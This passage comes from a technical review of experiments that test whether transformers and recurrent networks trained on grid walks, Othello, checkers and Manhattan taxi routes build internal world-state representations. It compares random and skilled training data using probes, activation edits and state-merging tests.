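Optimal prediction didn't require the network to represent the belief states linearly either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the same process perfectly without doing so. The finding that trained transformers represent them linearly is therefore about training and doesn't follow from the theory of prediction.

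*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* extends the comparison to existing language models, which read sequences from 40 hidden Markov models without further training. For each process, one can calculate how much better a linear probe should do if the model tracks beliefs than if it tracks only next-token distributions. The measured advantage followed the calculated one across the processes.

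### Walks that must end at a set point

A process closer to a board game comes from Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*. A walker starts at the centre of a grid, (0, 0), and takes exactly 20 steps left, right, up or down. There are three variants:

| Variant | Required end point | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Looper | (0, 0) | none |
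| Double endpoint | (−4, 0) or (4, 0), equally likely | none |
| Obstacle | (0, 0) | (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0) |

Once the end point is chosen, every 20-step path that reaches it and avoids the obstacles is equally likely. This corresponds to making all complete games equally likely, and the probability of each step can likewise be found by counting completions. The position and the number of steps taken are together a sufficient statistic for the rest of the walk.

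The next step alone requires less. Four probabilities that add up to one contain only three independent numbers, and Brenner and colleagues call a particular choice of these three numbers the effective field. For the looper, two numbers are enough. Let u = x + y and v = x − y, and let τ be the number of steps left. Each step changes u by Δu and v by Δv, both of which are either 1 or −1, and its probability is

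P(step) = ¼ (1 − (u/τ)Δu)(1 − (v/τ)Δv)

After four steps to the right, u and v are both 4 and τ is 16. The next step goes left with probability 0.39, right with probability 0.14, and up or down with probability 0.23 each. If the looper is back at (0, 0), each direction has probability 1/4 regardless of how much time remains. A predictor of the next step can therefore ignore the time at (0, 0), although the time affects later steps.

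Brenner and colleagues trained 36 one- and two-layer transformers on the first eight steps of these walks. All of them came within 0.015% of the lowest possible loss.

The transformers computed their predictions in two stages. After the first attention step, the activations represented the full sufficient statistic in the form x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps taken. These three numbers explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the average activations for each state. Later in the network, the activations came to resemble the effective field, which is all the output depends on.

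In the first stage, attention averages the moves so far, giving each about equal weight. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down. After right, right, up and left, for example, the average displacement is (1/4, 1/4), and multiplying by the four steps taken gives the position (1, 1). A similar average over the position codes (the vectors that mark a token's place in the sequence) gives the time. Averaging discards the order of the moves, which doesn't affect the future of the walk.

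The first stage was nearly the same in networks trained on different variants. Brenner and colleagues measured similarity using a score that equals 1 when two networks arrange the same states in the same shape, ignoring rotation and scale. After the first attention step, well-trained networks from different variants scored between 0.95 and 0.97, about as high as networks trained on the same variant. The lowest score, 0.72, involved the one-layer obstacle networks. After the feedforward step, similarity between variants dropped sharply. For the looper and the one-layer obstacle networks, it fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

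### Three positions with the same next step

Brenner and colleagues placed the obstacles so that some positions would have the same next-step distribution. At (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), obstacles block left and right, so the walker goes up or down with equal probability. The probabilities for later steps differ. A step up from (0, 0) leads to (0, 1), where left and right are equally likely, but a step up from (2, 0) leads to (2, 1), where left is more likely because the end point is in that direction.

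After the first attention step, the coordinates that separate these three positions still fit the activations well over all states together. This suggests that the networks kept the positions apart even though the next prediction is the same at all three, but Brenner and colleagues did not test the three positions directly.

The one-layer transformers show that saving the information for later can't be the whole reason the networks computed it. In those networks, attention reads only the original moves and their places in the sequence, so a later step can't access the position computed at an earlier one and has to calculate its own average from the start. Even so, a probe could read the coordinates after attention in the one-layer obstacle networks, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.91 on states left out of the fitting. A better explanation is that averaging the moves is a first step towards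 predicting in every state that takes little computation, and making an exception for three of them would bring no benefit. Brenner and colleagues similarly attribute the extra detail to the architecture.

Most of the 60 recurrent networks also trained on the same walks came equally close to the lowest loss. Recurrent networks have to keep the three positions apart because they can't reread the moves. Probes could recover both the coordinates and the effective field from their activations, but the coordinates explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in the average activations, and there was no separate stage in which they dominated. The transformers represented the position more clearly than the recurrent networks did, even though they could have postponed telling the three positions apart. A clear map inside a network is therefore poor evidence that prediction required one at that moment.

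### Goals and randomness

These walks have a goal, yet predicting them requires the full position and time. The looper's position matters only because of the goal. All four directions remain possible throughout the eight steps shown to the networks, so the position never rules one out. If the walker had no end point and chose every step uniformly on an open grid, each direction would always have probability 1/4, and an exact predictor would need no state.

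The walks are also very random. Even four steps from home, the looper's next step has an entropy of 1.91 bits, out of a maximum of 2 for four choices. A predictor that doesn't know the position has a loss of 2 bits on every step. Averaged over the networks' predictions, knowing the position reduces the loss by only about 0.02 bits per step, or 1%. The transformers learned to use the position anyway, and their loss on the looper was only about 0.00002 bits above the minimum. A small reduction in loss can therefore be enough for a network to learn the state, at least when the state is easy to compute and examples are plentiful.

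The usual claim probably depends on how strongly the goal restricts the paths in the data. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Spens and colleagues (2025) compared small language models trained on exploratory random walks with ones trained on goal-directed paths. The models trained on random walks developed map-like representations that no longer depended on explicit directions in the input. The models trained on goal-directed paths relied on regularities in those paths and continued to need the directions. Further training on random walks helped one of these models generalize, but its underlying method seemed to stay the same. These results support the usual claim for highly structured paths and suggest that a network may keep using a shortcut after the data become more varied.

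### Beliefs about more than one player

In a real game, the players' private information can matter as well as the position. Ehrlich and colleagues, whose proof about separate beliefs was discussed earlier, also trained transformers on the joint output of two interacting agents with hidden memories. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about each agent from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992.

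They then tested whether the network used these beliefs. They replaced the part of the activations that represented the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence, and compared the new prediction with the correct prediction for the altered belief. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct one, but it didn't work well for some of the processes they tried. Because the test measures only the next prediction, it shows that the beliefs affect the output, but not whether the network keeps distinctions that matter only later.

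Separate beliefs saved less when Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions. In one process, exact beliefs take 8 numbers when both agents' actions are visible and about 22 when one agent's are hidden. In the trained networks, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the last layer rose from an average of 16 to 27, and was higher with hidden actions in all ten comparisons.

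Their results also bear on a problem that Shai and colleagues raise about board games. A belief state with one probability for every possible position would be far too long for a network's activations, so the network would have to compress it. One way is to keep a separate belief about each part. With five agents passing messages in a circle, a joint belief takes 59,048 numbers and separate beliefs take 40, and the trained networks used about as many directions as the separate beliefs did. Because an Othello history determines the board, storing each square separately loses nothing. Sixty-four squares with three possible contents take 128 numbers, whereas a probability for every arrangement would take about 3 × 10³⁰.

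### From small processes to large games

The small processes leave out much of what makes a large game hard to learn. The looper can reach only 203 combinations of position and time in its first seven steps, through 21,844 histories. Each network trained on about 179 million examples, so a typical seven-step history appeared thousands of times. Brenner and colleagues measured the loss over all possible histories and note that this doesn't test generalization. In chess or Othello, most positions are new to the network, so a network that has learned the state can differ greatly from one that has memorized common continuations.

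The walker's position is also unusually easy to compute. The order of its moves doesn't affect where it ends up, so a single average over the moves is enough. In Othello the order matters, because each move's flips depend on the earlier ones. Even if exact prediction requires the state in both cases, a network may easily learn to compute the walker's position but only approximate the Othello board.

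Hidden states are also harder to recover when they account for only a small part of what the network has to predict. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on text with a hidden variable that takes eight values. A probe on the best layer recovered the belief state with an R² of 0.49, far below the nearly perfect fits in the smallest processes. The probe's most probable value was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an optimal observer.

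## Othello networks trained on random and on tournament games

The claim that predicting random play demands more world state began with a comparison by Li and colleagues, who trained two Othello networks of the same design, one on random games and one on tournament games. They could read the board much more accurately from the network trained on random games. But that network was also trained on about 178 times as many games, so the difference may be due to the amount of data rather than how the players chose their moves.

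### The two sets of games

The 140,526 tournament games came from two websites. Li and colleagues trained on 80% of them, about 112,000 games, and kept the rest for testing. For the random set, a program generated 20 million games for training and another 3.8 million for testing. Both networks had eight layers, a vector of 512 numbers for each place in the move list, and about 25 million adjustable weights.

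An Othello game lasts about 60 moves, so the tournament set contains roughly 6.7 million moves and the random set about 1.2 billion. The network has about four times as many weights as the tournament set has moves.

Li and colleagues describe the random games as uniform samples of complete games, while Nanda describes them as games made of uniformly chosen moves. Nanda's description is much more likely to be right, because making all complete games equally probable requires counting the possible completions, and Othello's game tree is far too large for that. Li and colleagues also score some of the network's predictions by their divergence from a uniform distribution over the legal moves, which is the correct target only if the program that generated the games picked each move uniformly.

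### How often the top prediction is illegal

Li and colleagues went through the test games move by move and checked whether the move that the network rated most probable was legal.

| Training games | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 93.29% |
| Tournament games | 5.17% |
| Random games | 0.01% |
| Random games, none opening with C5 | 0.02% |

The last row shows a test for memorization. The training data excluded every game that began with C5, one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The network still predicted legal moves in those games almost as reliably as before. It must have learned something that carries over to new move sequences, though some of the boards in those games can also arise from other openings.

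The network trained on tournament games has an error rate more than 500 times that of the network trained on random games. This ratio exaggerates the difference in how well the two networks track the board, because the test is easier for a network trained on random games.

Suppose that neither the random-play network nor the tournament network can determine one disc's colour, and that a corner move is legal with probability 0.6 given the information they have. Nine other moves are certainly legal. The best prediction for random play gives the corner a probability of 0.6 × 1/10, or 0.06, and each of the other moves about 0.10, so the top prediction is legal whatever the disc's colour. If tournament players take this corner 90% of the time when they can, the best prediction for tournament play gives it a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. This makes the corner the top prediction even though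 it is illegal 40% of the time. Both networks have the same information about the board, but only the tournament network's top prediction can be illegal.

### Reading the board with probes

Probes allow a more direct comparison. Li and colleagues trained these classifiers to predict, from the activations after a given layer, whether each square was empty, black or white. A classifier that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time.

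They started with linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations. These were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer of both networks, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer of computation did far better. The table gives their error rates, as percentages of squares:

| Layer | Random games | Tournament games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
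| 1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 12.4 | 26.4 |

At the best layer, the probe gets about one of the 64 squares wrong for the network trained on random games, six for the tournament network and 16 for the untrained one. The probe beats guessing even on the untrained network because random weights preserve some information about the moves.

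The tournament network had therefore learned a good deal about the board. Its error rate is 63% below the untrained network's, compared with 93% for the network trained on random games. It is easy to work out from the list of moves which squares are occupied, so most of the difficulty is in working out the discs' colours. If all of the tournament network's errors were about colour, about one disc in five would still be given the wrong colour.

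In the network trained on random games, the probes for the board state improve up to the seventh layer, while in the tournament network they stop improving after the fourth. The tournament network's later layers may help choose between legal moves. The network may also have learned only the parts of the board that take few steps to compute.

Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiment with 100 random seeds, and the error rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance in training the probes doesn't explain the gap. The published comparison has one network for each set of games, so it doesn't show how much two networks trained on the same games would differ.

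### My discs and your discs

The linear probes' poor results depended on how they labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well if it labels discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Let r be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

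c = r × t

is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. If the activations contain r and t as separate numbers, a linear probe can read r directly but can't compute c, because no weighted sum of r and t equals their product. A probe with an extra layer can compute it, which explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded.

Labelling discs as own or enemy, rather than black or white, also suits the game, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. A network that stored colours would need two versions of the rule, or would have to convert the colours first.

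The finding strengthens the case that the network trained on random games has a world model, since Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require, among other conditions, that the function reading out the state be simple. It also makes Li and colleagues' linear results a poor basis for comparing the two networks, since their linear probes tested for black and white discs in both.

### Changing the board inside a network

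Even if the board can be read from the network's internal state, it might have no effect on the predictions. To test this, Li and colleagues changed one square in the network's representation of the board and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match the new position.

They gave the network the start of a game, chose a square and a new content for it, and adjusted the activations x at the last move until the probe reported the altered board B′. Each adjustment was a small step

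x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's cross-entropy loss when B′ is the correct answer and α is the step size. This is the same procedure that trains a network, except that it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on activations that still reflect the original board. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the change in every layer from the fourth to the last. Starting much earlier interfered with layers where the board was not yet well formed, and starting much later left too few layers to work out the new legal moves.

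They compared the network's N most probable moves with the N moves that were legal on the altered board, and counted every illegal move on the network's list and every legal move missing from it.

| Altered boards | Errors without the change | Errors with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per position therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The unreachable boards are the stricter test for memorization, because no game in the training data could have led to them.

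These results come from the network trained on random games. Nanda later used a simpler method to change the same network's board representation, reversing and rescaling the activations along the single direction that separates "mine" from "theirs" for a square.

Li and colleagues present their results for the tournament network as pictures instead of error counts. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the tournament network, those squares usually mattered too, but so did many others.

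The pictures cover only a few positions, but they fit the earlier argument that a skilled player's choices can depend on features of the position that don't affect which moves are legal. They are also evidence that the tournament network uses the board to predict moves. It seems to use more of the board for each prediction than the network trained on random games does, although it represents the board less accurately.

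### The dispute over the gap

Commenters on *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, debated the tournament network's errors. One suggestion was that many legal moves never appear in strong players' games, so those games don't show the difference between a bad move and an illegal one.

The post's author accepted that top-level games can't rule out a version of Othello in which some stupid move is illegal, but doubted that a learner would find that version as plausible as the real rules. The author was fairly sure that a person could infer the correct rules from a thousand top-level games. Othello has only one rule for legal moves, and it applies the same way everywhere on the board.

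The author also objected that mistaking bad moves for illegal ones would not explain why the tournament network predicts illegal moves. A network that made this mistake would follow rules that are too strict, but any move those rules allowed would still be legal, including its top prediction.

This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the rare-move explanation. In another version, if some ways of flipping discs are rare in tournament games, a network may learn them badly and get the colours of some discs wrong. It would then predict moves that are legal on the board it has computed but illegal on the real one. Another commenter argued that a network can learn the rules perfectly and still predict illegal moves, because it has to reconstruct the board from the move list and may make mistakes. Giving the network the position instead of the move list would test only whether it has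 learned the rules.

The author first suspected that the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy, but later thought the main cause was too few games. A network with 25 million weights trained on about 112,000 games can lower its training loss by memorizing details of particular games that don't help with new ones.

Li and colleagues' experiment can't settle the dispute because it changes the players and the number of games together. Only two of the four combinations have a result, given here as the best probe's error rate:

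| | About 112,000 games | 20 million games |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | not tested | 1.7% |
| Tournament play | 9.4% | not tested |

The error rate rises by 7.7 percentage points as you move down and to the left in this table, and the results fit any split of that rise between the two causes. The theory doesn't determine the split either, because knowing the position can provide more or fewer bits of information about an expert's next move than about a random player's, and we can't tell from the rules which case tournament Othello resembles.

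Limited variety in the tournament positions is a less likely cause of the illegal predictions, at least if Li and colleagues tested each network on held-out games of the same kind as its training games. The test positions would then resemble the training positions, so a network could do well without being able to handle unusual ones.

The top-left cell would be fairly easy to fill by training the same network on 112,000 of the random games. *Othello World*, the repository for Li and colleagues' code, offers both sets of games for download, and its default training run needs eight graphics processors with about 12 gigabytes of memory each. If the probe's error rate stayed near 1.7%, the number of games couldn't explain the gap. If it rose to 9% or more, the number of games could explain the whole gap without any effect of skill. Filling the bottom-right cell would probably require a strong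 Othello program to play millions of games against itself, with enough randomness to keep the games from repeating.

### A comparison in checkers

In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) compared 22,607 human checkers games with 16 million random ones, an even larger imbalance than in the Othello experiment. Their program chose each move of the random games uniformly at random.

Their networks predicted one character at a time. A single move such as "11-15" takes several characters, and captures use an "x", as in "15x22", so the networks had to learn the notation as well as the game. Joshi and colleagues had each network generate 100 games and counted the legal moves before the first mistake in each. They also used linear probes to read the state of the 32 playable squares, with the relative labels that had worked in Othello.

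| Eight-layer network | Legal moves in 100 generated games | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 4,808 | 86.6% |
| Random games | about 100 | 87.2% |
| Untrained | not reported | 75.7% |

The network trained on random games produced almost no legal play, and the board was about as readable in its activations as in those of the network trained on tournament games. Under both the usual claim and the objection about the number of games, it should have done better in both comparisons.

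Both results have other possible explanations. Joshi and colleagues report that training was much less stable on the random games, so the network may not have finished learning to predict them. Their count of legal moves also favours human games. When a network generates a game, it draws each character at random from its predictions, and a single improbable character can end the count. A network trained on human games concentrates its predictions on a few familiar moves, so this happens less often. It may also have memorized games. With batches of 100 sequences over 600,000 training steps, it would have seen each human game more than 2,000 times, and could have scored well by reproducing them.

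The probes avoid these problems, but they fall well short of recovering a complete board from either network. At 87% accuracy, they get about four of the 32 squares wrong. The study does show that legal play doesn't always go with a readable board, so neither can be used to measure the other. It leaves the same two combinations of players and number of games untested as the Othello experiment, so it doesn't separate the effects of these two factors.

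### What a network trained on random games computes

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) studied an Othello network trained on random games and found that it works out the position differently from a person, who would replay the game and apply the same rule for flipping discs after each move. The paper concludes that the network probably uses many independent local rules, each covering a small part of the board, but doesn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

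Some of these rules determine what is on the board. For example, one neuron in an early layer takes part in such a rule by detecting whether B4 is occupied. If B4 is empty, this neuron suppresses another neuron that would otherwise contribute to the update.

Some other neurons, in the middle and later layers, each respond to a particular arrangement of discs that is enough to make a particular move legal. Their F1 scores are above 0.99, which means that they almost never respond without the arrangement or miss it. Their activity feeds directly into the prediction for that move, and interfering with them changes the prediction.

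This method suits Othello because a move is legal if it outflanks discs in at least one of the eight directions. Each combination of a square, a direction and a number of outflanked discs is one pattern to check. There are 960 such patterns for the 60 squares where players can place discs, an average of 16 per square. A network of this size normally has more than 16,000 feedforward neurons, enough to check each pattern separately. If the board is correct, these checks identify exactly the legal moves.

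A programmer would write the rule once and apply it to every square, but a transformer has no loop for doing this and must finish its work in a fixed number of layers. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that, for this architecture, storing general rules and applying them repeatedly may be no more efficient than storing the full conditions for each square, and that the network may already be close to the best available method.

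A network can therefore track the state and still use local rules to find legal moves, since the rules take the board as their input. Using local rules to reconstruct the board is riskier, because whether a disc flips can depend on the colours of up to seven others in its line, and those colours depend on earlier flips. A rule that checks only a few of these conditions may be right in nearly all the games a network sees and still fail on an unusual order of moves. If such orders hardly ever occur, more training on similar games would do little to correct the rule.

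The network also appears to use regularities that don't depend on the current board. According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, some neurons become active at certain stages of the game regardless of the moves played, perhaps because some squares are more often playable early or late. Even when players choose at random, the rules make some moves more common than others at a given stage. A network that represents the board imperfectly can lower its loss by learning these frequencies, so training on random games doesn't remove every shortcut.

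The evidence supports saying that the network trained on random games tracks the state in the sense that a simple probe can read nearly all of the board from its activations, and its predictions depend on that board as the rules require. This meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions for a causal world model. Meeting them does not guarantee exact prediction, because an average over ordinary test games can hide failures after histories that random play almost never produces. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare the continuations a network allows after different histories that lead to the same board.

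## Tests of whether networks merge and separate the right states

If a network tracks the state, it should make the same predictions after any two histories that lead to the same state. After two histories that lead to different states, its predictions should differ for at least one continuation. Vafa and colleagues built a test for each requirement, using only the network's predictions. They applied the tests to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and to the two Othello networks from the previous section. In both cases, the network trained on random data did far better. But some of the gap comes from the tests themselves, because a network can score lower for correctly predicting that skilled players avoid a legal move.

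### The compression and distinction tests

Both tests use the 0.01 threshold mentioned earlier to decide which moves a network accepts. A continuation counts as accepted if every move in it passes.

The compression test picks a state at random and two histories that lead to it. The network generates 30 complete continuations of the first history, using only moves it accepts. The test then checks the same continuations after the second history. If any move falls below the acceptance threshold, the pair scores 0; otherwise it scores 1. The compression precision is the average score over many pairs.

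A predictor that gives every move the same probability after every history would pass this test perfectly, because it treats all histories as the same state. It would fail the distinction test, which uses two histories that lead to different states. The correct answer is the boundary described earlier, which for the histories R and L in the two-column game is LL, LRL and RLL. These continuations are legal after R but not after L. Distinction recall is the share of the boundary continuations that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

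To compute distinction precision, Vafa and colleagues take the shortest continuations that the network accepts after the first history but rejects after the second, and measure the share that the rules also allow only after the first. The complete boundaries for Manhattan are too large to list, so they look five turns ahead for the true boundary and sample 30 continuations for the network's.

### Three sets of routes through Manhattan

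The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. A transcript gives the origin and destination, then a list of turns such as N or SE, then an end marker. The end marker is legal only at the destination, so the state has to include both the current intersection and the destination, which makes about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues built three sets of routes. They trained a small and a large network on each and kept whichever predicted held-out routes better.

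| Routes | How they were made | Training sequences | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Shortest path between the two ends of a real taxi ride | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest | The same, after adding random delays to the streets (50 versions) | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Random | 3 to 100 random legal turns from a random intersection | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

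By the usual measures all three networks do very well. Given a new origin and destination, the shortest-route network finds the true shortest path 97% of the time. The new tests separate the networks sharply:

| | Shortest | Noisy shortest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
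| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The random-route network tells different states apart almost perfectly, yet it fails to merge half of the pairs that it should.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks could cope with being pushed off course. The network picks its top turn at each step, but with some probability the experimenters replace that turn with a random legal one. They make sure that the destination stays within reach. The table gives the share of routes that are valid:

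| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest | Noisy shortest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

In a harsher version, the replacement is the legal turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The random-route network then produces valid routes 93% of the time at a detour rate of 50%, and 51% of the time at a rate of 75%. The other two networks do about as badly as before.

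The shortest-route network's score in the 1% column overstates how well it handles detours. The routes in its training set average about 38 turns, so roughly 68% of the test routes (0.99³⁸) would have no detour at all. That is about the share that succeeded (0.69, or 0.66 in the harsher version). The network seems hardly ever to recover from a single wrong turn.

### The same tests on Othello

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that at least two of them reached by different moves.

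| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With a 1% chance of a random detour at each move, 66% of the tournament network's games stay legal throughout, and with a 10% chance only 5% do. The network trained on random games stays at 96% or better at every detour rate tested, up to 50%, even when the replacement is the legal move it rated least likely. An Othello game has about 60 moves, so about 55% of games would have no detour at the 1% rate. Because 66% stay legal, the tournament network can therefore continue legally after some detours, though not many.

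Without detours, all of the tournament network's games are legal. Li and colleagues, however, found that 5% of top predictions on real tournament games were illegal, and at that rate nearly every 60-move game would contain a mistake. The results probably differ because a network that always plays its own top move stays in the lines it has seen most often.

### What a perfect predictor would score

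Under uniform legal play, a threshold of 0.01 separates legal from illegal moves exactly, as long as there are fewer than 100 legal moves. Skilled players may choose a legal move less than 1% of the time, and a network that predicts their play correctly will then assign that move a probability below the threshold.

Suppose a player in the two-column game opens with L or R equally often, and after that picks L with probability 0.995 whenever both columns are open. The policy has full support, so a perfect predictor recovers the rules completely by the standard of Proposition 2.3. But wherever both columns are open after the first move, the predictor gives R a probability of only 0.005, so the tests treat R as rejected.

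For the histories R and L, in that order, the boundary contains three continuations. The perfect predictor accepts only LL after R, because the other two, LRL and RLL, each include an R that the player hardly ever chooses, so its recall is 1/3. With the histories swapped, the predictor accepts LR after L, since the second L fills the left column and forces the R. It rejects LR after R, because both columns are still open when the player would have to choose R. But LR is legal after both histories, so the predictor's distinction precision is zero. Its compression precision is 1, because this player's later choices depend only on the position.

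Shortest routes are a more extreme case. The training set has a single route for each origin and destination, so a perfect predictor accepts only one turn at each intersection. No continuation in a boundary is the start of another, so at most one can lie along that route. If the boundary has ten continuations, recall can't exceed 0.1. Precision also falls, since the predictor can reject a continuation after the second history just because it leads away from that history's destination.

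The distinction scores of 0.20 and 0.35 are therefore poor evidence about whether the shortest-route network confuses intersections. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a perfect predictor of shortest routes gives every other turn a probability of exactly zero. Vafa and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 down to one in a million, and this network's recall stayed between 0.16 and 0.29.

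The compression test doesn't have this problem with shortest routes. If two of them reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the rest of the route is identical, and a perfect predictor would score 1. But Vafa and colleagues create the test's histories by walking randomly backwards from the chosen intersection. These histories seldom look like the start of a shortest route, so the training data don't determine what should follow them, and a perfect predictor could continue them in any way. The network's score of 0.10 is therefore useful as a measure of how it generalizes to unfamiliar histories.

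With noisy routes, the correct predictions after two histories can differ even when the histories are familiar and share the same intersection and destination. This is because the turns so far are evidence about which of the 50 sets of delays produced the route, much as a chess player's moves are evidence of their strength. A predictor that merged the two histories would pass the test but predict the data less well.

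Small errors also lower a network's score more when the players are skilled. In the random-play Othello network that Nanda examined, the probabilities of legal and illegal moves are far apart, on either side of the 0.01 threshold. Probabilities for skilled players' moves can fall anywhere, including close to 0.01, where a slight difference between two predictions can put them on opposite sides of the threshold. A single Othello pair can involve over 1,000 such checks, and failing one gives the pair a score of 0.

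The detour test needs no threshold, because it considers only the network's top choice, but it still has the problem of coverage. One wrong turn produces a history that never occurs in the shortest-route data but is normal in the random data. The detour results are still strong evidence about what these networks learned. A driver who knew the map could find a new way to the destination. The networks trained on efficient routes can't, but predicting efficient routes didn't require them to.

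### Amounts of data and sizes of network

The random set has about 31 times as many sequences as the shortest-route set, and the network trained on it has about 17 times as many weights, so comparing those two networks reveals little about the effect of the policy. The noisy-route network is a better comparison because it has the same design and size as the random-route network. The noisy-route network trained on a third as many sequences but went through them five times instead of once. It processed about 8.4 billion symbols in all, against 4.7 billion for the random-route network, according to the training budgets that Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) compiled in *World Modeling in Transformers*.

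More training therefore can't explain why the random-route network does so much better than this one, but more varied data might. Both sets of efficient routes follow real taxi rides, which cluster in some parts of the city, whereas the random routes start from every intersection equally often. So the random routes differ from the efficient ones both in how they are chosen and in how evenly they cover the city. Training a network on only 2.9 million random routes would help separate the effect of the amount of data.

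Beckmann and colleagues also examined the released networks' internal activations, which avoids the threshold. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over visits to it, then identified later positions by finding the closest average. They tested each network on the type of route it was trained on. This simple method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections in the random-route network, but for only 17.1% in the noisy-route network and 12.7% in the shortest-route network.

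This supports the usual claim better than the distinction scores do, though the result depends on the method. On the shortest-route network, a trained probe identified 92.3% of positions, while the averages identified only 53.9%. This network does encode location, but in a less tidy form.

The representation of the current intersection seems to affect the next turn less in a network trained on shortest routes than in networks trained on random routes. Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to replace the current intersection with a different one, next to the destination, and checked whether the network's next turn was correct from the new place. The edit raised the success rate from 3.8% to 26.8% in the shortest-route network, and from almost zero to between 82% and 87% in three networks trained on random routes.

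### Why the random-route network merged only half the states

Vafa and colleagues took the random-route network's low compression score as a sign that its map is incoherent. They also drew a map from 6,400 of its routes, adding a street wherever an illegal turn required one. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map looked much closer to the real one.

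Beckmann and colleagues disagree. They examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, 94 of which failed. In every pair, the network's activations identified the correct intersection after both histories. By that measure, the network had merged the histories, and the failures arose later, during the continuations.

To check this, they took 60 pairs of 12-turn histories and changed only the destination:

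| Distance to destination (turns) | Compression precision | Illegal turns per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

Every row uses the same histories, and the network located the intersection correctly in 99.8% of cases. If the score measured only whether the network merges those histories, it should not fall from 0.98 to 0.17.

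The proposed mechanism is interference. The network represents each intersection as a direction in its activations, and these directions overlap because about 4,500 of them are packed into a small part of the available space. The signal for the true intersection is normally much stronger than the others, but it weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, which can lead the network to treat an illegal turn as legal. Such states are rare in training. States with at least 60 turns made and 20 to go make up 0.1% of states in held-out random routes and 5.4% in test routes, but they produce 57% of the illegal turns in those test routes. In Vafa and colleagues' control, by contrast, the mistakes are evenly scattered.

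When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, compression precision rose from 0.52 to 0.69. So lost location information explains part of the failure, but probably not all.

The test's strictness may explain some of the rest. Thirty continuations of 80 turns make 2,400 checks, and if failures were independent, a failure rate of about one in 3,500 checks would fail half of all pairs. Vafa and colleagues' own variations of the test are consistent with this. The network scored 100% when they compared only the next turn. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised its compression precision to 0.79 and left its distinction recall at 0.97.

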